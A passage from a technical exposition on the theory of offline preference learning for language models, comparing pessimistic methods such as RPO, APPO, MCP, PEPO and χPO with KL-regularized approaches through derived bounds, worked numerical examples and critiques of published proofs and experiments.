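More comparisons don't relax this limit. Suppose 1% of comparisons pair c with b, the rest pair a with b, and c is clearly the best response. With λ = 2, the learned policy returns c only 2% of the time, even with a million comparisons, 10,000 of them involving c. If it returned c more often, the inner minimization would treat c as worthless. With that much data, a policy trained using a confidence set or a likelihood penalty with a shrinking η would have moved to c.

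### Why alternating does not need the swap

For a single-step problem, the inner step of each round finds the reward function r_k that minimizes the objective for the current policy π_k. The policy step then multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ρ·r_k(x, a)), for a small step size ρ, and renormalizes. After T rounds, the procedure outputs a uniform mixture of all the policies visited.

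The standard guarantee for this multiplicative update is that, for any sequence of rewards, no fixed policy would have earned much more on average over the rounds than the policies visited. Wang and Zhou's version bounds the difference by 2·r_max·√(2·log|A|/T), where |A| is the number of responses. The bound on the gap to the target grows by this term plus the solver's average error over the T rounds.

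This argument never exchanges the maximum and the minimum, so R does not have to be convex. In the earlier example where RPO failed, it had to choose one of two reward functions. The first, r₁, gives u the highest reward and v none. The second, r₂, does the reverse, and both give s a reward of 0.6.

With alternating updates, the inner step selects r₁ whenever v becomes too likely and r₂ whenever u does. It selects r₁ in about 47% of rounds, so u and v each earn about 0.47 per round on average, less than the 0.6 that s earns every round. Starting from equal probabilities with ρ = 0.1, the policy returns s more than 99% of the time after 500 rounds. The mixture of all 500 policies returns s about 82% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.57, compared with 0.16 for the RPO policy.

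The number of rounds is a problem for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, log|A| ≈ 1,082. If r_max = 3, reducing the optimization term to 0.1 takes about 7.8 million rounds, each with its own inner minimization. Starting from the reference policy instead of a uniform one replaces log|A| with the target's KL divergence from the reference policy. With the divergence of 69 from the earlier example, the method still needs about 500,000 rounds.

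### The theorems for APPO and MCP

Kang and Oh give two algorithms, both for sequences of states and actions. APPO-rollout assumes that the transitions are known or that the learner can run policies in the environment without collecting new preferences. It samples sequences from the current policy, finds the reward function that minimizes the penalized objective on them, estimates how much reward each action would lead to, and applies the multiplicative update. The assumption always holds for text because the learner can generate responses at will.

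The main algorithm drops that assumption by searching over value functions instead of reward functions. A value function f determines a reward through the Bellman equation, which sets the reward at each step to f at that step minus the expected value of f at the next. The policy's advantage over the data is then the sum, over the states in the data, of f at the policy's action minus f at the recorded action. The algorithm can therefore work from recorded sequences and a fitted transition model, without sampling from the policy.

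Wang and Zhou quote how much data APPO needs to come within e of the target. One part is of order C_tr²κ²H/e², where H is the number of steps and C_tr is the whole-sequence probability ratio from FREEHAND's analysis. The other part grows as 1/e⁴, which gives the slower rate of N^(−1/4). This second part depends on the class of value functions but not on κ or the class of rewards, so it seems to concern the unlabelled sequences that APPO also uses, with the labelled comparisons keeping the faster rate.

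MCP searches over reward functions and transition models together, with a separate penalty for each. Its theorem bounds the gap by the sum of three terms, up to constants:

- r_max·√(log|A|/T) for stopping after T rounds,
- κ·r_max·C₁·√(log(M/δ)/N) for errors in the reward,
- r_max·(C_P + M_P)·H·√(log(M_trans/δ)/N) for errors in the transitions, where M_trans measures how rich the class of transition models is.

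C_P is a coverage coefficient for the target's transitions. M_P is the largest value of a similar ratio over all policies that the algorithm visits. Keeping M_P small may require data that cover much more than the target, so in general the theorem needs more than single-policy coverage. For text, the transitions are known, so the third term disappears. The theorem also requires setting the two penalty weights according to C₁, C_P and M_P, none of which can be computed from the data.

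The printed proof has a gap in the reward term. It uses a lemma from Zhan and colleagues that reward errors on the data are small, but states it for every function in R, which cannot be right because R may contain a function that gives everything the same reward. The lemma holds for functions that fit nearly as well as the best one, but the proof applies it to the functions that the inner step selects, which may not fit that well. The triangle-inequality argument above repairs this part if λ is at least C₁, which is slightly stricter than the theorem's condition that λ be of order C₁. A smaller error is that the first term omits a factor of H, which it needs when the policy acts in H steps.

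| Method | Comparisons needed for a gap of e, up to logarithms | Inner problem |
|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | C²κ²/e² | Exact minimum over the confidence set for every policy |
| Likelihood penalty | (C² + 1)²κ²/e² | Exact penalized minimum for every policy |
| APPO | C_tr²κ²H/e², plus a 1/e⁴ part | One exact penalized minimum per round |
| MCP with known transitions | C₁²κ²r_max²/e² | One exact penalized minimum per round |

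With an unrestricted reward class, C is about √C_tr and C₁ can be as large as C_tr. The entries in the last three rows therefore all grow as C_tr², and only FREEHAND's grows as C_tr.

Both papers call their methods tractable, and they are more tractable than FREEHAND because the inner problem no longer has a likelihood constraint and concerns one policy at a time. But the pseudocode still requires an exact minimizer in every round, and neither theorem states how the guarantee degrades when the inner step stops early. The error accounting above shows how it degrades in terms of the average error over all the policies visited.

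### What the experiments ran

The version of MCP that Wang and Zhou tested differs from the one in their theorem. It returns the last policy instead of a mixture, adds a term that pulls the policy towards actions in the data, and simulates only about two steps ahead. In each round it restarts the reward model from the maximum likelihood fit r̂, then lowers the policy's value by gradient descent. Stopping the descent early therefore leaves the reward close to r̂, which is not pessimistic.

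The tests use eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons, which a script labelled from the true reward. MCP has the best average rank, 2.25, against 2.81 for APPO and 2.88 for a method that trains on an ordinary fitted reward model. But APPO has the highest average success rate with 1,000 comparisons, 56.1%, against 53.6% for MCP and 50.8% for the ordinary reward model. With 500 comparisons, MCP's average success rate is 48.7%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 49.2%.

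Results vary widely across tasks. On pressing a button from above with 1,000 comparisons, MCP succeeds 63% of the time and the ordinary reward model 8%. On sweeping, the figures are 21% and 88%. On a lever-pulling task, MCP made little progress without its reward penalty, so the penalty matters there. The experiments used three seeds per task and did not include text, so they don't settle whether the approach would help a language model.

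### The minimum over a few reward models

Training k reward models and taking the lowest of their k values for each policy approximates the inner minimum with much less computation. If all k models belong to the confidence set, this lowest value is never below the true minimum. The excess is again ε(π), and it is largest for policies on which all k models err in the same direction.

For linear rewards, we can estimate how far a small ensemble falls short of the confidence set's pessimism. Minimizing over the confidence set subtracts √(2ζ) standard errors from a policy's estimated value, which is 2 for ζ = 2 and about 4.4 for ζ = 9.9. If the k models in the ensemble were fitted to independent datasets of the same size, their estimates would scatter by one standard error, and the lowest of five would be on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean. It would take about 27 models to reach 2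 standard errors and more than 100,000 to reach 4.4.

Most ensembles have less spread than that, because their members all train on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. With linear rewards and a unique best fit, the members would be identical, and taking their minimum would add no pessimism. Neural networks do differ across seeds, but these differences come from initialization and data order and need not reflect what the comparisons leave undetermined.

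Many implementations take the minimum separately for each response and then average over the policy's responses. The result is lower than the minimum of the averages, and it can even be below the worst case over the confidence set. In the example with r₁ and r₂, it gives both u and v a reward of zero, although neither r₁ nor r₂ gives zero to both. So a response-level minimum can be too pessimistic about some policies while still overrating responses on which the members agree.

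Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. They trained five proxy models on the same labels with different seeds, then optimized either the lowest score or the average score minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n generated answers, these objectives practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. The benefit persisted when 25% of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

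In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied the errors that reward models share. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each with five further seeds, then compared ensembles of five that shared a pretrained model with ensembles of five that did not. Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons often rated the answers of a policy trained against one of them differently. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

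Neither kind eliminated the problem. For instance, policies trained to be helpful put too many of their answers into lists, and all the reward models scored this highly. An exact inner minimization would search for a reward function that fits the labels without rewarding lists everywhere. Five ordinary training runs are not directed toward such a function, because each one only maximizes fit to the labels and does not also minimize the policy's reward.

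### An ensemble with a proof

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO). PEPO obtains a low estimate by taking the smallest of a set of independent estimates, rather than by searching for a worst-case reward function.

PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a DPO loss modified to make each estimate slightly cautious. If a beat b in 4 of 5 comparisons, ordinary maximum likelihood gives a reward gap of log(4/1) ≈ 1.39. PEPO's loss has the effect of adding two more comparisons that a did not win, so the gap becomes log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. With hundreds of comparisons, the correction is negligible.

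Each member's policy implies a reward for every response, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. These constants could differ between members and make their minimum meaningless, so PEPO subtracts each member's average implied reward over responses in the other parts of the data. It then takes the lowest implied reward for each response. The policy that maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty has a closed form, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the smallest of the L members' probabilities after the same correction. This requires no inner solver, so the minimum is exact.

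The proof needs at least one of the L estimates to lie below the truth for every prompt and pair of responses. Suppose each estimate does so with probability of at least 1/4. The chance that all L are too high is then at most (3/4)^L, and making this smaller than δ/(|X||A|²), for |X| prompts and |A| responses, leads to the theorem's choice

L = (7/2)·log(|X||A|²/δ), rounded up.

With this L, the gap to any target policy is with probability at least 1 − δ at most of order

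√( C*·e^(r_max)·|X||A|²·log(1/δ)/N ),

leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of r_max. The gap here includes the KL penalty. C* is the average probability ratio between the target and the distribution that generated the data, with the average taken over the target's own responses. For large β there is a second bound of order 1/(βN), with the largest probability ratio in place of the average one.

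PEPO's bound has the 1/√N rate and depends only on coverage of the target. Unlike the likelihood penalty's bound, it doesn't get worse when the coverage coefficient is unknown. C is at most about √C*, so RPO's factor of C² + 1 can grow as C*, while PEPO's factor is √C*. (The paper's detailed comparison puts RPO's dependence at (C*)², but a footnote gives C*, which is correct for this definition.) PEPO also doesn't need a baseline policy that the data are known to cover, as RPO does. This matters when the answers come from proprietary models whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

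The proof covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and every response has its own parameters and nothing generalizes. Even there, the number of members, L, is not small. For one prompt and three responses with δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19 members, so 100 comparisons leave about five for each. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives about 7,600 members, and the factor |A|² makes the bound meaningless. Members also have to be independent, and all of them can overrate a response that appears in no comparison. One form of the analysis deals with this by subtracting an extra penalty, which is larger for responses that are rarer in the data.

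The experiments use two to four ensemble members. They share one frozen language model and differ only in small trained adapters, which saves memory but gives them a shared source of error on unfamiliar responses. In a test with 20 possible answers, three members worked best, whereas the formula with δ = 0.05 gives 32. The cautious shift is constant in the language-model runs, but in the theory it depends on how often each pair appears.

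Sampling from the exact PEPO policy is also slow. It requires drawing a response from one ensemble member and accepting it with a probability that depends on how far the lowest probability any member assigns to it falls below that member's own. As the members diverge during training, almost all responses are rejected, and answering the 805 benchmark prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. The main experiments therefore take the minimum token by token, a method with no proven guarantee.

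Taking the minimum at each token can be far more pessimistic than taking it over whole-response totals. Suppose two members have log ratios of +0.1 and −0.1 at each of 100 tokens, with the signs assigned at random. The lower of their two totals is typically around −0.8, while the sum of the lower values at each token is −10. The paper notes that the token-level estimate is still pessimistic but does not bound its estimation error, so we can't tell how well it competes with a covered target.

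PEPO nonetheless performs well. On answers generated by a pool of other models, DPO's win rate against the starting model rises for a few epochs and then drops, while PEPO's rises and levels off once L is two or three. At their best epochs, PEPO wins 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, while DPO with an imitation loss wins 69.7% and 72.4%. The imitation loss here uses rejected as well as chosen answers, so this baseline is not quite RPO as Liu and colleagues implemented it. All runs use one random seed, so the reported standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect only variation between prompts.

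*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* identifies its most important open question as finding a DPO-like method for policies that generalize across responses, with single-policy coverage and no knowledge of how the data were generated. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so developers can use it as the last step of training but cannot easily train further from its output.

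## Penalizing distance from the reference model instead

PEPO avoids an inner solver by taking the minimum over a few estimates. Another way is to enlarge the set of candidate reward functions until the minimum has a formula. If candidates no longer have to belong to R, and the only limit is how far they may be, on average, from the fitted reward, then the worst case equals the estimated value minus a penalty on the policy's distance from the reference model. This distance is the χ² divergence, not the KL divergence that developers normally use.

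### A worst case with a formula

Suppose we know only that the fitted reward r̂ has a root-mean-square error of at most ε on responses from the reference model. Every function r with

E_ref[(r − r̂)²] ≤ ε²

is then a candidate for the true reward. For a policy π, let w = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) be its probability ratio to the reference model. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so the χ² divergence is

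χ²(π) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_ref[w²] − 1.

Now write h = r − r̂ for the error. Averaging over π is the same as averaging over π_ref with weights w, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[h] = E_ref[w·h] ≥ −√E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[h²] ≥ −ε·√(1 + χ²(π)).

The choice h = −ε·w/√(1 + χ²(π)) has a mean square of exactly ε² and attains the bound. The inner minimum is therefore

V(π) = E_π[r̂] − ε·√(1 + χ²(π)).

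The worst reward function underrates each response in proportion to how much more often the policy gives it than the reference model does.

If a policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives that response probability 0.25, the ratio w is 4 on that response and 0 elsewhere. Then E_ref[w²] = 0.25 × 16 = 4 and the penalty is 2ε. If the response instead has probability 0.01, E_ref[w²] = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 and the penalty is 10ε. Making the response 25 times rarer therefore multiplies the penalty by 5, and it multiplies the standard error of the response's average rating by the same factor. The KL divergence only rises from 1.39 to 4.61.

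Comparisons bound errors in reward gaps rather than reward levels, but this changes little. If D is the root-mean-square gap error on pairs of responses from π_ref, and π_ref is the baseline, the penalty becomes (D/√2)·√χ²(π), which is 1.2D and 7.0D in the two cases.

### What the larger set costs

FREEHAND's confidence set fits inside this larger set if D is of order κ√(log(M/δ)/N), because every reward function in the confidence set predicts the data with an error of about that order. The larger set therefore still contains the true reward, so V is still a valid lower bound. The gap to a target policy is at most √2·D·√χ²(π_t), which keeps the 1/√N rate and depends only on coverage of the target. This approach does not require searching for a worst-case reward function.

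However, the guarantee replaces the coverage coefficient C, which uses the structure of the reward class, with a ratio that depends only on probabilities. For the target, 1 + χ² equals C*, the average ratio in PEPO's bound. Restricting the reward class can make C small but does not change C*.

For long responses, √(χ²/2) can be much larger than C. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the number of p's in a response of 100 tokens. The reference model picks p half the time at each token, and the target picks it three quarters of the time. The target averages 75 p's and the reference model averages 50, while the counts in two reference responses typically differ by about 7. This gives C = 25/7.07 ≈ 3.5. But 1 + χ² is 1.25^100, about 4.9 billion, so √(χ²/2) is about 50,000, and the same guarantee takes roughly 200 million times as much data.

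The larger set contains functions that underrate exactly the responses the target prefers and rate all other responses nearly correctly. A function defined by a single weight on the number of p's cannot do that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use tighter, structure-aware coverage, and say that their own techniques appear unable to achieve this.

### χPO

χ² preference optimization (χPO), which Huang and colleagues introduced, turns this kind of pessimism into a single training loss. It uses a multiple of χ² instead of the square root, and adds a KL term:

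maximize E_π[r] − β·( χ²(π)/2 + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

The KL term has a technical role. Under χ² alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and their rewards can no longer be recovered from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and the guarantee stays the same if one multiplies that term by any constant between 0 and 1, excluding 0. The best policy then satisfies

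r(x, a) = β·φ( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) + a term depending only on x, where φ(z) = z + log z.

As in DPO, the last term cancels in comparisons. The loss is

L_χPO(π) = −average of log σ( clip[ β·φ(w⁺) − β·φ(w⁻) ] ),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and clip cuts the difference off at ±2·r_max. DPO has log z in place of φ(z) and no clipping.

The extra z increases the penalty on large ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the optimal policy's ratio is at most 1 + r_max/β, compared with e^(r_max/β) under KL alone. For r_max = 3 and β = 0.1, those limits are 31 and about 10 trillion. With the same β, if one response stays at its reference probability, a response with one more unit of reward gets about 8.8 times its own reference probability, compared with about 22,000 times under KL alone.

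RPO makes the reward fit pessimistic by adding an imitation loss. χPO fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood and applies pessimism only in the step from reward to policy, so it needs no minimax swap. Any policy is exactly optimal for the reward it implies, because the penalized objective is concave and φ comes from setting that objective's derivative to zero.

This also makes early stopping less harmful than in RPO. The unfinished policy is still the right pessimistic policy for its own implied reward; that reward only fits the data less well. An excess loss of ε₁ adds order ε₁ to the squared error in preference probabilities, so the bound keeps its rate if ε₁ shrinks as 1/N, whereas the RPO bound, with its prescribed coefficients, needed accuracy of order 1/N².

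### The theorem and the choice of β

Let M be the number of policies in the class, and let V_max bound the difference in implied reward between any two responses. Write E = V_max·e^(2·r_max)·√(log(M/δ)/N). With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all targets at once,

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · ( E·√C* + β·C* + E²/β ).

The Cauchy-Schwarz derivation explains this form. For any β, the square-root penalty ε√C* is at most βC*/2 + ε²/(2β). A policy's score with the simpler penalty βC*/2 can therefore exceed its true value by at most ε²/(2β). Adding the underestimate at the target gives

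J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β).

A large β holds the policy back from good targets, while a small one lets it exploit errors in the fitted reward. The best choice, β = ε/√C*, makes the total 2ε√C* but requires knowing C*. With β = ε instead, the total is ε(1 + √C*)²/2, which is larger by a factor of 1.1 at C* = 4 and 3 at C* = 100. If the target gives every token of its 100-token responses 1.1 times the reference probability, C* is about 14,000 and the factor is 30, so matching the total from the best β would take about 900 times as much data.

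Huang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff. When the coverage is unknown, setting β on the order of 1/√N gives a bound proportional to C*, while tuning β for the target improves this to √C*. They also show that a single value of β achieves the better bound for all targets, but this value depends on the unknown coverage and true value of every policy, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

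The exponential factor is also worse than FREEHAND's. Clipping at twice the reward range ensures that any implied gap beyond the clip is wrong by at least r_max and must produce a poor fit. But the slope constant then has to cover the doubled range. For r_max = 3, it is about 405, compared with 22 for FREEHAND's κ.

### What χPO assumes

χPO requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This is realizability in another form, and it depends on β. The class can otherwise have any shape, so the convexity condition that RPO's proof needs is gone. V_max must also be finite, and it multiplies the bound. The clip in the loss does not enforce this, because it limits only what the loss sees.

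A variant called χ²-RLHF avoids V_max by keeping a separate reward model with a bounded output. It then trains the policy with a smoothed χ² penalty that caps the probability ratio. If the policy optimizer falls short of the maximum, the bound grows only by the shortfall. Sampling prompts for this step adds another error, but the prompts need no labels, so developers can make this error small by using more of them.

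The strictest assumption is that both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, the model whose probabilities appear in the penalty. If they come from elsewhere, χ² measures distance from the wrong distribution. PEPO's guarantee holds even when the data distribution is unknown.

In the earlier example with responses s, d, u and v, the reference model gave u and v a probability of 0.1 each, but annotators only compared s with d, so r₁ and r₂ fit the labels equally well. If maximum likelihood picks the wrong one, χPO with β = 0.1 returns the worthless v 29% of the time and earns 0.42, below the reference model's 0.52. With β = 0.01, it returns v almost always. If the responses in 100 comparisons had come from the reference model, u and v would each have appeared about 20 times, and the data would probably have distinguished the two reward functions.

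The Bradley-Terry assumption is also essential. Huang and colleagues construct two problems with general preferences, which may be circular. Each problem has a well-covered policy that no other policy beats on average. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, the expected shortfall from that policy is at least 1/8 in at least one of the problems.

### Why KL regularization alone is too weak

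The KL penalty is also a worst case over a set of errors, but a much less plausible one. Let u = r̂ − r be the amount by which the fitted reward overrates a response. A standard variational formula for the KL divergence gives

β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = max of E_π[u] over all u with E_ref[e^(u/β)] ≤ 1.

Subtracting the KL penalty therefore yields a valid lower bound if the overestimates have a small exponential average. A response with reference probability p can then be overrated by at most β·log(1/p). Data from the reference model do not ensure that this condition holds. A response of probability 1/(2N) may well never appear in N comparisons, and its estimated reward can then be wrong by the whole range. If the range is 1, the penalty covers this error only if β is at least 1/log(2N), so β can shrink only logarithmically as N grows. Requiring a root-mean-square error of at most ε instead allows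 an error of up to ε/√p, which covers the same case with ε of order 1/√N.

The two-reward counterexample against RPO illustrates this. The data contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward function ranks the worse one higher. The common response a₀ has reward 1/2 and reference probability 1/2, and a fourth response has reward 0. Both policies below use the same wrong reward function, with β = 1/√N.

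| Penalty | N | Share of a₀ | Share of the wrong rare response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 100 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL plus χ² | 100 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |
| KL | 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| KL plus χ² | 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.50 |

Always returning a₀ would earn 0.5. With 100 comparisons, the KL penalty alone lowers a₀'s probability below its reference value, although a₀ is the best response in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this to DPO's known tendency to lower the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses during training.

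A larger β would prevent the collapse, but it leaves too much probability on mediocre responses for other prompts. The full construction includes a second prompt where this happens. When the rare responses are missing from the data, the gap to a well-covered policy is at least about 0.043/log N for every β, so bringing it below 0.001 would take more than 10^18 comparisons. The proof covers DPO with any weight on the imitation loss, including zero.

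### The experiments

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
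| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The two methods are practically tied at their best settings, but χPO better tolerates long training and a small β. This is partly expected, because χPO adds a second penalty to the KL term, so the same β restrains it more. A comparison at equal divergence from the reference model would be a stronger test of whether χ² is the better penalty.

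The loss in these runs also differs from the one in the theorem. Probability ratios of whole responses made training unstable, so the experiments used a clipped power of z in place of z, with the exponent and the weight on the KL term chosen by search. The chosen exponent appears to be 1/4 in five of the six settings. According to the paper, such weaker penalties keep a single-policy guarantee, with slightly worse rates. But repeating the derivation above with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy-Schwarz gives a rate of N^(−1/5) for an exponent of 1/4, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

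### Fast rates for the regularized objective

Other work seems to reach the opposite conclusion about KL regularization. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that the suboptimality gap in a KL-regularized problem shrinks at a rate of 1/N, even when the data is only required to cover one policy. Halving the gap therefore takes twice the data instead of four times as much. The result holds for both numerical rewards and comparisons.

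The gap in this theorem is a gap in regularized value, J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). If π_β is the policy that maximizes J_β, then for every policy π

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

A small error in the reward shifts log-probabilities by that error divided by β, and the KL divergence between two nearby policies is roughly half the variance of the shift. The loss in regularized value is therefore about the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. Squared errors shrink as 1/N, so the loss does too. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, overrating one by 0.1 and underrating the other by 0.1 lowers the regularized value by only about 0.005 at β = 1.

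KL regularization supplies only the curvature in this argument. The pessimism comes from an uncertainty penalty, which Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts from the estimated reward of every response before computing the policy. For general reward classes, the penalty depends on how far two functions in the class can disagree about a response relative to their average disagreement on the data. Like C, this penalty uses the structure of the class, but computing it for a neural network requires a search over pairs of reward functions for each response. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the fast rate to the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, for which an earlier analysis of learning from comparisons had reached only the slower rate.

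*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues get a 1/N rate without pessimism, by using the fitted reward directly, but with a factor of e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. A plausible reason is that no optimal KL-regularized policy can exceed the reference probabilities by more than that factor, so the reference model covers all such policies to some extent. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 500 million. It stays below N only if β is above 1/log N, which is the same order as the threshold in the counterexample.

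Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, make the strongest claim, that KL regularization can replace pessimism in games with m players. Their 1/N rate is for a regularized equilibrium and includes a factor of e^(m/β). They also assume that the data cover every possible policy of any one player while the others follow the reference, which amounts to full coverage when there is only one player.

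### From regularized value to true reward

For any target policy, the definition of J_β gives

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ] + β·KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

The fast rate shrinks the bracket but not the last term, which is β times the divergence. Suppose the target always returns the same 100-token response, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a 50% chance. The divergence is then about 69. At β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues describe as standard for DPO with one epoch of training, the last term is about 3.5, which exceeds the whole reward range of 3 however many comparisons there are.

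The last term is small only when β is small, but the bracket is of order 1/(βN). Balancing the two gives β of order 1/√N and a total that is again of order 1/√N. Lowering β may also worsen coverage, because the fast-rate theorem requires the data to cover π_β, which moves further from the reference model as β falls.

Ji and colleagues locate the change of rate for S prompts, A responses and numerical rewards between 0 and 1. With C_max as the largest probability ratio between π_β and π_ref, and up to logarithms, the gap in regularized value is

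- S·A·C_max/(βN) if β is above √(S·A·C_max/N),
- √(S·A·C_max/N) if β is below that.

Both ranges have matching lower bounds. With one prompt, ten responses, C_max = 10 and N = 10,000, the threshold is β = 0.1. The gap is of order 0.01 at β = 1, but of order 0.1 at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The theorem for RPO sets β = 1/√N, which is 0.01 here, below the threshold and so in the slow range.

A fast rate is therefore useful to a developer who sees closeness to the reference model as part of the goal and would keep β fixed even with unlimited data. The 1/√N lower bounds of Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues still apply if the goal is to find the policy with the highest true reward.

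## Setting the coefficient when the constants are unknown

The guarantees for FREEHAND and for the likelihood penalty assume that developers set ζ or η using formulas that contain quantities they usually can't work out. In practice, developers choose the value by trial and error. This weakens the proof for the likelihood penalty less than one might expect, but developers can't compute the size of the resulting bound.

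### What the formulas contain

FREEHAND prescribes ζ = c₁·log(M/δ). For the likelihood penalty, Liu and colleagues prescribe η = √(24·log(M/δ)/N)/κ′, with κ′ = (1 + e^(r_max))².

| Quantity | Effect on ζ | Effect on η | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons N | Almost none | Falls as 1/√N | Everyone |
| Failure probability δ | Logarithmic | Weaker still | The developer chooses it |
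| Reward range r_max | Almost none | Falls roughly as e^(−2·r_max) | Nobody, unless the developer imposes it |
| Richness of the class M | Proportional to log M | Proportional to √log M | Upper bounds exist for simple classes |
| Universal constants | c₁ | 24 | Anyone who works through the proof |
| Coverage coefficient C | None | None, though the best η is proportional to 1/C | Nobody, because it involves r* |

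The reward range causes the most trouble, because comparisons can only bound it from below. If annotators prefer a to b in all 100 comparisons, preference rates below 97% are implausible at the usual 95% level, so the reward gap is probably at least 3.5. But the same labels are compatible with a gap of 6 or 60. A developer can impose a range by bounding the reward model's output, but if the true rewards spread more widely than that, the proof fails because the reward class no longer contains r*.

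For linear rewards, we can at least calculate an upper bound on log M. Suppose there are d features, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most r_max. The standard volume argument then gives log M ≤ d·log(1 + 2·r_max/ε), where ε = 1/(6(1 + e^(r_max))N) is the resolution in the theorem. With 60,000 comparisons, each feature adds about 15 to the bound when r_max = 1 and about 20 when r_max = 5.

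A log covering number of 100, which the calculations below use, therefore corresponds to only five to seven features. For a linear reward on 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, the bound on the log covering number is about 61,000. Using that figure instead of 100 would multiply η by 25. The features of real responses may lie close to a much lower-dimensional subspace, in which case the bound is too high by an amount that is hard to estimate.

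ζ has the advantage that it hardly depends on the reward range. It can still be very conservative. With c₁ = 1, which is enough for a finite class, and log(M/δ) = 100, the confidence set subtracts √200 ≈ 14 standard errors from a policy's estimated value under linear rewards. The usual large-sample approximation for six features gives ζ ≈ 6.3, or 3.5 standard errors. That approximation requires a smooth model with a unique best fit, which neural networks don't have.

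### The numbers for 60,000 comparisons

With N = 60,000 and log(M/δ) = 100, the square root in the formula for η is exactly 0.2. The table shows this value divided by κ′, as in the published formula, and by κ, a tighter slope constant that the proof also allows. The bounds are for a well-covered target with C = 1 and omit the KL term.

| Reward range | η with κ′ | Bound with κ′ | η with κ | Bound with κ |
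|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0145 | 0.69 | 0.039 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00045 | 22 | 0.0090 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.000009 | 1,116 | 0.0013 | 7.5 |

No policy can be worse than another by more than the reward range, so a bound above that range guarantees nothing. For r_max = 1, the published bound is 0.35·(C² + 1), which stays below 1 only if C is less than about 1.4. The KL term adds another 0.28 for a target whose divergence from the reference model is 69, as in the earlier 100-token example, bringing the total to 0.97.

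For r_max = 5, the published bound is at least 558 for every target, even one with C = 0. Reducing it to 1 at C = 1 would take about 75 billion comparisons. With κ, it would take 3.4 million, a large but conceivable number.

Correcting the Hellinger step in the proof changes C² + 1 to 2C² + 1, which multiplies every bound in the table by 1.5. The published bound for r_max = 1 then rises to 1.04, which exceeds the reward range and so is no longer informative. With κ, the bounds for ranges of 1 and 3 are 0.38 and 1.7, still below the range. For a problem of this size, the theory therefore gives an informative bound only with the tighter constant, a modest reward range, good coverage and a very simple reward class.

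### Missing the prescribed value

Suppose one runs the method with s times the prescribed η. The part of the bound that comes from underestimating the target grows by a factor of s, and the slack from noise in the likelihood shrinks by the same factor. The main term changes from C² + 1 to

sC² + 1/s.

| Multiple s of the prescribed η | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 20 |
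| 1/3 | 3.3 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 101 |
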